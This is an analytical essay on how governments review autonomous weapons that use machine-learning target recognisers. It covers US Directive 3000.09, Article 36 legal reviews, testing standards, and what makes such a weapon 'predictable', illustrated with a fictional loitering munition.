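# Predictability and Reliability Criteria for Machine-Learning Weapons in Government Reviews

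## Weapon reviews and learned components

A weapon review is a government's examination of a new weapon before its armed forces may use it. The reviewers want to know whether the weapon works, whether the people who launch it can tell what it will do, and whether they can use it within the law. These questions are more pressing when the weapon selects its own targets, because nobody looks at each target before the weapon strikes. Such autonomous weapons have existed for decades, and they do not need machine learning. The Israeli Harpy drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it receives with an onboard library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match. It does this with ordinary software, as Gregory Allen pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington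 research institute.

Review rules developed around machines like the Harpy, whose software follows only rules that a programmer wrote down. Engineers can list the states such a machine can be in (searching, homing, aborting) and the conditions that move it from one state to another, then test each entry. American policy calls the second list the "state transition matrix". Most of the reviewers' work ended with these tests. *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a note from the barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, describes this as a finish line: soldiers later carried the same weapon that the reviewers had assessed, and only a significant modification required another review.

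A learned component is a part of a weapon whose behaviour comes from training on data, rather than from rules that somebody wrote, as in older software. Engineers can still list the states of a weapon that contains one, but they cannot list all the camera images that will move it from searching to attacking, because training determines which images trigger that change and nobody specified them.

The loitering munition in this example is fictional, as are its figures. It is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles while it searches for a target and destroys itself when it strikes. Its crew sends it to search a 10 by 10 km area for armoured vehicles. A trained image recogniser examines the camera images, and the munition may strike anything the recogniser accepts as a target, without further human approval. On its test set, the recogniser detects 95% of armoured vehicles and labels 1% of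 non-targets as targets, which is its false alarm rate.

### Policy review, legal review and testing

Before this munition reaches a unit, three kinds of work must happen, and people often confuse them. Two are decisions, made by different people for different reasons. The third is testing, which provides evidence for both decisions.

A policy review is a defence ministry's decision on whether a weapon meets the ministry's own rules. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive usually cited as 3000.09. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War; its official list, *DoW Directives*, still carried the 2023 text in August 2026.) Three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, when a programme moves from trying out technology to engineering a product: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary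 for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including certain defensive systems that an operator supervises. The invented munition would need the review. Its crew picks a class of target, "armoured vehicles", and the machine selects individual vehicles, which is enough to make it autonomous under the directive's definitions.

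A legal review determines whether a state could use a weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires the treaty's more than 170 parties to conduct such reviews. However, a 2019 count cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) found fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

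Countries differ in who reviews new weapons. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts either a committee or a single official, provided that the reviewer knows the law of war and can draw on technical, medical and military experts. The fullest comparison of national practice is *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which used a questionnaire to set out the procedures of nine countries, including Britain and the United States. The US Department of Defense (2017) answered that it had no single review body. Instead, an authorised attorney reviews each intended acquisition, so an army munition goes to the Judge Advocate General of the Army, a navy one to the Navy's, and so on. The Army's lawyers were already reviewing weapons during the First World War, when they gave an opinion that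 newly designed armour-piercing ammunition was lawful, though pilots hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

The ICRC wants a legal review at the design stage, further reviews as prototypes appear, and in any case one before the state signs a production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon has to conduct its own review rather than rely on the seller's. The United States follows a similar sequence, with a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding.

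The directive makes the legal review a condition of the policy review, but the two are separate procedures and can reach different results. Lawyers might find the hypothetical munition lawful on condition that commanders use it only in open desert, away from towns. Senior officials could accept that finding and still refuse the weapon, for example because nobody had planned how to detect a decline in its recogniser's performance. Policy approval, however, cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful.

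Testing takes two main forms. Developmental testing happens while engineers are building the system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system in conditions meant to resemble combat. In the United States, the service that wants the weapon carries out both. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. A separate official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the standards for operational testing and approves the test plans of the largest programmes.

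The directive also requires "verification and validation", which it does not define. In ordinary engineering usage, verification means checking whether a system meets its written specification, and validation means checking whether a system that meets the specification does what its users need. Suppose the specification for the munition requires the recogniser to detect 95% of the armoured vehicles in a certain collection of images. Verification then requires only counting how many it detects. Validation is harder because the recogniser may correctly detect armoured vehicles that the commander would not consider targets, such as a burnt-out tank or one that belongs to an ally. The recogniser could therefore pass verification and fail validation even if its code has no errors. Developmental testing is mostly used for verification and operational testing mostly for validation, but each involves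 some of both.

Lawyers and policy officials both use the test results. The ICRC says legal reviewers should consider the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, among other things, and should have the power to order further tests. Buchan adds that reviewers must know enough about the weapon to understand how its makers trained it and what the test results mean, though they need not be technologists.

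### How a learned component works

To build the recogniser, people first collect many thousands of images and label each one as showing an armoured vehicle or not. If they mistake a certain type of tractor for a tank, the recogniser will tend to learn the same error.

Next comes training. The model is a long formula with a great many adjustable numbers in it, often millions, which engineers call weights or parameters; "internal values" will do. For any image the formula produces a score between 0 and 1. At the start the internal values are arbitrary and so are the scores. The training program runs an image through the formula, compares the score with the label (1 for a vehicle, 0 for anything else), and shifts each internal value slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this over the whole collection, many times. Write x for an image, y for its label, w for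 the internal values and f for the formula, so that the score is

s = f(x; w).

Training then searches for values of w that make the average error between f(x; w) and y small across the training images. The procedure does not specify that the model should look for tracks or turrets. A model that comes to respond to turrets does so because this lowered the error, and responding to sand would also have lowered it if most of the tanks in the collection happened to stand on sand.

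Someone sets a threshold t, and the munition treats an image as a target when its score s is at least t. With a threshold of 0.8, a score of 0.83 leads to a strike and a score of 0.79 does not. A score of 0.83 does not by itself mean an 83% chance that the object is a tank, although people often read it that way. With a lower threshold, the munition treats more armoured vehicles as targets, but also more tractors. Raising the threshold does the opposite. The munition's two figures, 95% and 1%, therefore apply only at the same single threshold setting. Unlike the internal values, the threshold is a single number that a reviewer can read, question and ask the makers to change.

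The figures come from a test set, labelled images that the developers kept out of training. If it held 1,000 images of armoured vehicles and 10,000 images of other things, the recogniser accepted 950 of the vehicles, missed 50, and wrongly accepted 100 of the others.

How much should a reviewer make of such a result? Buchan worries that where nobody can explain why a model separates soldiers from civilians so well, its good record may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong as it stands. A high score on a large test set that the model has never seen is very unlikely to be luck, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows the mechanism. The trouble is how far the result carries. Without an explanation a reviewer has little ground for extending it to images unlike those in the test set, and war is good at producing such images. (Engineers call the difference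 between the two distribution shift.)

The recogniser is also only one part of the munition. Programmers wrote the rules that keep the munition inside its 10 by 10 km area, arm the warhead and end the flight when fuel runs low, and engineers can test these rules with conventional methods. CSIS similarly asks whether the whole F-35 fighter would become an "AI-enabled" weapon if the programme office used machine learning to improve one of its many sensors. The label matters less than how directly the model's output leads to the use of force. In the invented munition, a score above the threshold is enough to trigger an attack.

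### Frozen, retrained and learning in use

What a test result is a result about depends on whether training has stopped.

A frozen model's internal values do not change in use, but only when the makers replace the model with a new one. The recogniser that passed the tests is therefore the one that flies, and the original end point of the review still applies until a new version arrives. Given the same image twice, a frozen recogniser returns the same score, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The weapon's behaviour is still not simple, because the munition turns towards what it detects, follows moving vehicles and can meet a scene unlike anything in its training.

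A model retrained between missions is better thought of as a series of frozen models. The makers collect new images, perhaps of vehicles under a new enemy camouflage net, label them, retrain the model, and load it before the next launch. CSIS describes the new data set as usually larger than the old one and closer to current conditions, and warns that a model can lose performance if its makers are slow to retrain it. However, test results for one version apply only to that version.

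A model that learns during use changes its internal values in response to what it encounters, possibly in flight. Nobody tests the new values before the weapon acts on them. If such a munition passes its trials on Monday and picks a target on Friday, its recogniser will have changed in between, and the trial figures of 95% and 1% will no longer apply.

Legal writing sometimes fails to distinguish these cases. Buchan says that testing has its limits where a system is "capable of machine learning", because the system goes on acquiring knowledge throughout its life. This is true of systems that learn during use, but not of a frozen model, which was trained by machine learning but no longer learns. A reviewer who misses the distinction could impose restrictions on a frozen recogniser that make sense only for one that keeps changing, or could accept old test results for a weapon that has changed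 since it was tested.

Evidence is poor on whether the weapons that armed forces field use software that is frozen, retrained or still learning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes several current cases. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence called an autonomous loitering munition and which can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had selected, even after losing the radio link. Anduril's Altius drones recognise and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. These accounts describe the operator's role but not which kind of software each weapon uses. It is hard to confirm from outside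 that the V2U has a learned component at all because, as CSIS noted, Russian manufacturers routinely describe automated systems as AI whether or not they use machine learning.

A loitering munition most likely carries a frozen model that its makers replace from time to time. Training takes labelled images and far more computing than scoring does, and an aircraft that destroys itself on its first strike could make little use of anything it learned there. The Department of Defense directive is consistent with this. It calls for tests that a weapon's algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed on new data, which suggests that engineers send out updates. But this is an inference from engineering and policy wording, and none of the reports on these weapons confirms it.

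It is also unclear whether the United States fields anything like the invented munition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". According to Just Security a month later, there was no known report that American forces had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known direct official statement that they had not. The Pentagon official's statement comes close to such a denial, but it covers only AI and would not rule out a weapon that works like the Harpy.

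## What the United States directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sets the American rules for autonomous weapons, and a new version is overdue. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gave the secretary of war 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review so that the rules keep up with fast-changing AI.

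The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending, and no new text seems to have become public since. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported the timetable for a new headquarters that will bring together the military's drone efforts, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, but did not mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence that the directive has not been revised, because the article is about something else and the department could have signed a revision without releasing it. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), so anyone outside the department has to work from that.

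The 2023 text revised the first version of the directive, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, told reporters in 2023 that the new version was "not a major policy change". He added that it does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A separate comparison by Breaking Defense found that the document had grown from 15 pages to 24. The additions included ethical principles for AI, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on what the services could build. The directive therefore sets conditions for approval that almost any kind of weapon could in principle meet.

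### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers armed systems with autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines and unexploded ordnance. Among the weapons it does cover, the Department of Defense exempts four groups from the senior review:

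- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets that an operator has selected, provided that they have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against very fast or massed attacks, and that fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
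- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which might include a radio jammer.

These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, not on whether it contains a learned component. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship is exempt from the senior review even if a trained model picks its targets. The Harpy would need the review if American forces bought it, although its software is conventional.

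A small design change could also make the invented munition semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt. For example, the crew could mark one vehicle on a screen, and the munition would home in only on that vehicle. It would also be exempt if the crew marked a particular formation of enemy tanks, because a formation is a specific target group under the directive's glossary.

The testing rules in Section 3 apply either way, to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever route a programme takes through the acquisition system and whether or not the secretary's staff oversee its tests. The altered munition would not need the senior officials' review, but its recogniser would still have to go through developmental and operational testing. The under secretary for acquisition must also ensure that acquisition guidance requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt.

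The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The waiver covers the two approvals and their checklists, but not Section 3 or the military departments' separate duty to conduct a legal review. In wartime, a munition could therefore reach the front without senior approval, but the directive would still require tests.

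### The technical demands

Paragraph 1.2.a, the general policy, requires engineers to design the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training, doctrine and tactics must together provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon meets three requirements. It must "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. It must finish its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The paragraph does not use the word "predictable", and its closest phrase is "function as anticipated".

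In the hypothetical munition, ordinary code can handle most of the task of staying within a set time and area, using a clock, a satellite position and a map boundary. Meeting the other requirements depends mainly on the recogniser. An adaptive enemy will hang nets over tanks and build plywood decoys, so the 95% and 1% figures are good evidence only if the test set included both.

The same paragraph requires safety features, protection against tampering, cybersecurity and controls that a trained operator can readily understand. It also calls for "technologies and data sources" that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Read literally, this requirement covers the technology and the data, so an engineer could claim to meet it by describing where the images came from, who labelled them and how training worked, without explaining any single decision. Explaining a learned component's decisions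 would be much harder, since nobody can read the reason for a score of 0.83 off millions of internal values. The directive does not define "explainable", so reviewers have to decide whether a description of the data and training is enough.

Under Section 3, testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which usually means unplanned behaviour that arises when parts of a system interact. They must also test repeatedly against cyberattack. For systems that incorporate AI, they must verify and validate that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". How demanding this test is depends on who writes those requirements and how broadly. If the munition's requirements mention only desert in summer, testers can confirm that the recogniser is robust without testing it on images of snow. The glossary refers readers to a separate strategy document for the meaning of "robust AI". It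 has no entry for AI, although several duties apply only to systems that have it.

The directive also separates the requirements for a weapon's AI from those for its other parts. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements. For AI, the under secretary works with the department's chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles. One of these principles, "reliable", bears on performance. It requires an AI capability to have well-defined uses, and the department to test its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The principle does not give testers a pass mark for a recogniser. The AI officer must also issue guidance on how to test AI in weapons.

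Section 4 has two checklists of seven items each, one for approval before formal development and one for approval before fielding. The first is mostly about designs and plans, and the second about what the developers have built and demonstrated. Some items on the first list have no direct counterpart on the second. The first list requires officials to verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", and that the weapon will stay within limits of time and area. The second has no separate item on either point, so a reviewer who wanted to know whether the finished recogniser mistakes tractors for targets would have to look in the general test results.

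The fielding list also requires that a monitoring regime be in place to identify changes in the operating environment, in "data inputs" and in use that could contribute to failures. This requirement matters a great deal for a learned component. A new camera on the munition or a new enemy paint scheme would count as a change in inputs.

The directive seldom specifies what evidence would meet a demand, but the wording usually implies a kind.

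| Demand | When it applies | Evidence it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgement over force | Design before formal development; demonstration before fielding | Design documents, then exercises with trained crews |
| The weapon keeps to limits of time and area, or breaks off | Before formal development | Analysis and simulation of the timing and boundary rules |
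| Design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | Before formal development | A description of the targeting logic, with expected error rates in likely surroundings |
| Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures minimise failures | Design before formal development; working features before fielding | Hazard analysis, then results of repeated cyber tests |
| Tests address reliability and effectiveness in realistic conditions | Plans before formal development; results before fielding | A test plan that includes enemy countermeasures, then test reports |
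| The AI is robust according to design requirements | Developmental and operational testing | Scores on labelled data and results of trials, set against written requirements |
| Testers analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour | Developmental and operational testing | Records of whole-system trials and simulations, including odd results |
| Makers can reprogramme the weapon quickly | Testing; again before fielding | A timed demonstration with new data |
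| Trained operators understand the weapon's functions and limits | Before fielding | Training records and trials of the controls |
| The programme can detect changes in environment, data inputs and use | Before fielding, and throughout service | A monitoring plan that names the data, the limits and the people responsible |
| Use of AI is consistent with the ethical principles | Plans before formal development; again before fielding | Records of data sources, design choices and intended uses |
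| Lawyers have reviewed the weapon | Preliminary review before formal development; completed review before fielding | Written legal opinions |
| Later changes have not degraded critical safety features | After initial operational testing | Regression tests |

### How much proof is enough

The 2012 version stated that testing and the related measures would "ensure" the properties in the policy paragraph. In 2023 the drafters changed this to "provide sufficient confidence", which is more accurate because no finite number of trials can rule out a failure in the next one. But Section 3 still says the purpose of testing is "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The drafters probably saw no conflict between an aim and a standard of proof. Even so, a reviewer who wants a stricter standard can cite Section 3 against a programme manager who is short of time and relies on the policy paragraph.

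The requirement to "minimise" failures is also weaker than it sounds. Under the glossary, it means reducing unintended engagements (force against things nobody meant to target) "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This qualification is reasonable, because the munition would be safest with a threshold that no image could reach, but it would then be useless. However, the Department of Defense does not define "acceptable", and leaves that judgement to the officials who approve the weapon.

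The directive defines failure, by contrast, very broadly, and includes failures caused by decoys, spoofing, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If the recogniser mistakes a plywood tank for a real one, the weapon has failed under this definition, even if its software ran correctly and its training images included no plywood tanks.

The required standard also varies with the stakes. Before formal development, officials check for plans to test the weapon "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders. By this logic, the munition needs stronger evidence if it will be used near a town rather than in empty desert, or if it carries a larger warhead.

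It helps to write down the kind of claim that testers would have to support. In its simplest form it would be:

with confidence c, at most a fraction p of uses under conditions E will end in an unintended engagement.

"Acceptable levels" corresponds to p and "sufficient confidence" to c. The directive gives some guidance on E, which must be realistic and include enemy action, but sets no value for p or c. One programme office could aim for p = 1% with 95% confidence, another for p = 5% with 80% confidence, and both could claim to comply.

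The fielding checklist is worded even more loosely. It has the officials verify that tests "assess" performance and reliability under realistic conditions, consistent with the potential consequences of error. Read strictly, this requires a suitable assessment but not a good result. That reading is probably too literal, since the general policy still requires sufficient confidence and the officials can refuse any weapon they distrust. Still, it is odd that the last check before fielding does not explicitly require the weapon to pass.

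The directive does provide for setting numerical thresholds, through the research priorities for autonomy in weapons that the under secretary for research and engineering oversees. These priorities include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive lists the thresholds alongside the development of new test methods, which suggests that the drafters thought they still had to be worked out. It sets no deadline for the thresholds and does not require anyone to publish them. Internal guidance could therefore contain thresholds that a reader of the directive would not know about, and nothing in the checklists requires officials to record the failure rate they accepted.

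### The dispute over flexible standards

Emil Michael, who now holds that research post, has argued for more flexibility. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* describes a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026 at which he said that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries can now do and what the United States learned in Iran. He wanted autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and he spoke of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within about 90 seconds of its launch. He said that such systems carry different levels of risk, which policy has to account for.

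He is surely right that one number would not suit both a mine hunter and an interceptor. A mine hunter that mistakes a rock for a mine wastes a charge, while an interceptor that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could start a war. The interceptor would therefore need a far stricter standard, however little time there is to decide, so flexibility can lead to stricter standards as well as looser ones.

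Another argument for flexibility is that people also die because of delay. The department already applies this reasoning to defences against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The memorandum does not change Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons usually aimed at uncrewed aircraft, and its reasoning is harder to extend to a munition that seeks out vehicles with people inside.

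Critics worry about how officials will apply a flexible standard when they are under pressure to approve weapons. In June 2026 Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone could properly analyse the risks to American troops within the memorandum's 90 days, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that a serious accident might lead a host country to withdraw access to its bases or airspace, a risk that a programme office could easily overlook. That possibility gives an adversary a reason to use deception to make a hastily fielded weapon cause such an accident.

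Senator Joni Ernst said at the May hearing that the department had requested $55 billion for its autonomous warfare group for 2027, up from $225 million the year before. She also said that AI targeting was advancing at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate".

The officials' judgement is hard to check because outsiders cannot find out what the officials have treated as acceptable in even one case. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. The department was still "largely unforthcoming" on the subject, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

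A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also gives some evidence on whether the department has the staff to exercise this kind of judgement. It covered officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors measured the projects against a 2021 memorandum, not the directive. But an autonomous weapon cannot pass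 the fielding checklist without a monitoring regime, so it would be worrying if its managers did not know whether it had one.

Congress may set some of the requirements itself. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel had approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* later urged lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" in the defence authorisation act for 2027.

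Michael's argument is the stronger one against a single threshold for all weapons, but it does not justify approving a particular weapon without a written threshold. If the department is reasonably concerned that an enemy could use a published error rate to design decoys, it can classify the number, and Congress can still read it.

### Reliable, robust, steerable and controllable

Any new directive must be consistent with the June memorandum's policy that all AI the national security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines each of the four words.

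Reliability is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". For the invented munition, the given conditions would be the places, weather and targets for which officials approved it. Its test figures would be evidence of its reliability under those conditions.

Robustness is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. This goes further than the ethical principle in the 2023 directive, which calls for testing within defined uses. If officials approved the munition for open desert and the wind carried it over a village, robustness would cover its behaviour there. Testers would therefore have to try the recogniser on scenes where nobody plans to use it. The definition does not specify the required level of performance.

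Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. The definition seems to fit a language model that follows instructions better than it fits an image recogniser. The makers of a frozen recogniser shape its behaviour when they choose labels and train it. Afterwards a crew can do little more than choose the search area and, if the design allows it, the threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the term as steerable to the commander's intent. That reading would suit a weapon better, but the definition does not mention commanders.

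Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results, and "take corrective action as needed". A loitering munition that has lost its radio link does not meet this definition in flight, unless corrective action can come later, such as grounding the rest of the batch. The 2023 directive addresses the same problem by requiring a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to end the attack or get further input from its operator. A munition with no link could comply by breaking off the attack on its own.

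The memorandum also makes it official policy to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It gives neither speed nor assurance priority, so whoever drafts the new directive has to serve both. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the government is bringing the testing of advanced AI models in-house, where the Biden administration had relied on a civilian standards body and voluntary participation, and that assurance is becoming a term of the contract. Contracts or other means must also prevent a company from materially modifying an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not replace the munition's recogniser with a retrained one on its own.

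The order also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard AI testing methods to the White House, which would review them before any publication. Those methods could supply some of the numbers that the 2023 directive lacks. But the order calls only for methods, and even a complete test method can leave the pass mark to whoever uses it.

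## What "predictable" means in a weapon review

Officials and engineers who call a weapon predictable may mean different things. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) started from the expectation that military AI should act as people anticipate, for reasons they can understand. He asked what predictability and understandability each mean, and how much of each a given use of a weapon requires. In *Mystery Machines*, its announcement of the report, UNIDIR said it was not clear enough how to measure or enforce the required levels.

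Later work has not settled the vocabulary. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, treats predictability and reliability as dimensions of transparency, alongside explainability. For a weapon review it is more useful to separate four properties:

- repeatability: the same input always produces the same output;
- technical predictability: performance in use stays near the level that testers measured;
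- operational predictability: a commander can foresee the weapon's effects in a particular place at a particular time;
- understandability: someone can say why the weapon acted as it did.

Nobody can check a claim of technical predictability, such as "the recogniser performs predictably", unless it specifies a margin and a set of conditions. For example, the makers of the invented munition might claim that the share of armoured vehicles its recogniser detects stays within three percentage points of the measured 95% under every condition on a list that includes summer, winter, dust and light rain. Testers could then look for a listed condition under which the detection rate falls outside that margin.

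Operational predictability also depends on what is on the ground. Suppose the recogniser keeps its 1% false alarm rate everywhere. In a desert area with 10 tractors and lorries, it would wrongly accept 0.1 of them as targets on average. In a farming district with 600, it would wrongly accept about six, and one is enough to trigger an attack. A commander who does not know how many civilian vehicles are in the area therefore cannot foresee what will happen there.

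### A shell, a frozen model and a consistent mistake

Artillery shells are not repeatable. A crew can fire ten of them with the same settings and get ten different points of impact, because propellant burns unevenly and the wind shifts. Gunners describe the scatter by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the shells land. If the scatter is equal in all directions and follows a bell curve, the chance that a shell lands within a distance r of the aim point is

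P(r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²).

For an imaginary shell with a CEP of 100 m, this gives 50% of impacts within 100 m, about 94% within 200 m and 99.8% within 300 m. (Real scatter is usually longer along the line of fire, and blast and fragments reach beyond the point of impact.) Nobody can say where the next shell will fall, but the weapon can still be predictable enough to use, because a commander can decide from these numbers whether to fire at a gun position 400 m from a school.

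A frozen recogniser is repeatable, so engineers can replay the images from a failed flight and reproduce the failure. But the munition will hardly ever receive the same image twice, because the sun moves, the aircraft banks and dust drifts past the camera. If the threshold is 0.8, a lorry could score 0.79 in one frame, just below it, and 0.81 in the next, just above it.

A frozen recogniser gives the same answer, right or wrong, whenever it is given exactly the same image, so anyone who had the image could predict the answer by running the recogniser. But the crew does not have the image before the munition flies. They cannot foresee the scene, or how the recogniser will score a scene unlike any in its tests, such as tractors half buried in snow.

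The third case is a recogniser that dependably strikes the wrong class of vehicle. Suppose the people who labelled the training images marked tracked excavators as armoured vehicles, and the recogniser now accepts 97% of excavators as targets, in all weathers. Its behaviour is repeatable and technically predictable. If testers never tried it on an excavator, the first strike on a building site will be unexpected. If they did, the commander can foresee such strikes and should keep the munition away from building sites. Either way, the weapon does not do what its users want. A reviewer who approved it because its behaviour was predictable would be treating a known fault as if it were no longer a fault.

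| Case | Repeatable? | Technically predictable? | Operationally predictable? | Understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shell with known scatter | No | Yes, for tested charges and ranges | Usually, as a probability | Yes, through ballistics |
| Frozen recogniser on a new kind of scene | Yes | Unknown | No | Only in part |
| Recogniser that accepts excavators | Yes | Yes, including the error | Only if someone has found the error | Yes, if someone traces it to the labels |

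Understandability can also mean knowing how a weapon works in general or knowing why it did one particular thing. Ballistics explains why shells scatter, but nobody can say exactly why a particular shell fell 60 m to the left. Reviewers accept this for shells because the scatter has known limits. Nobody can say exactly why a recogniser made a particular error either, but its errors have no known limits on scenes unlike those in its tests.

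### What a legal reviewer has to foresee

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state.

A few weapons are unlawful in all circumstances. A state that has joined the ban on blinding lasers can reject a new laser of that kind without studying where its troops would use it. Most weapons are lawful in some places and unlawful in others, depending on what they would do there, and the reviewer has to find out where the new weapon would be lawful.

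The Protocol's rules on attacks depend partly on what an attacker can foresee. An attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Commanders must also not launch an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage they anticipate. To make that comparison, they need some expectation of what the weapon will hit.

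A lawyer who reviews a rifle can leave most of this to the soldier, who will see the target and decide whether to shoot. The crew of the invented munition chooses only an area and a class of target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. Part of the judgement a soldier would make on the spot now depends on the recogniser's score. The reviewers have to examine that part before launch, because nobody will examine it afterwards.

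Article 36 is usually read as covering a weapon's normal or expected use, so the reviewer of a rifle need not consider that someone might shoot prisoners with it. The reviewer also does not have to foresee the result of each shot, since no artillery shell could meet that standard. The law requires some operational predictability, but Article 36 does not specify how much.

### Whether a learned component defeats the review

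Some critics conclude that no state can properly review a weapon whose targeting depends on a learned component. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can find that a weapon's use would be lawful only if it can foresee the weapon's effects.
2. Nobody can foresee the effects of a learned component outside the conditions in which testers tried it.
3. Therefore, the state cannot complete the review.

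The conclusion does not follow without the further premise that troops will use the weapon outside the tested conditions. Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that war makes this very likely, since an enemy has good reason to create conditions that the testers did not think of.

The first premise is true of a finding that a weapon is lawful, but a review can reach other findings. If nobody can foresee what the munition would do in a town, the reviewer can still conclude that the state has no basis for using it there. The UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafted a rule along these lines in its *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025). The draft prohibited the use of such weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law requires in the circumstances. Under that rule, being unable to foresee a weapon's effects is itself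 the ground for prohibiting its use. The reviewer can complete the review by writing "prohibited in towns, permitted in open desert", an answer Article 36 allows for with the words "in some or all circumstances".

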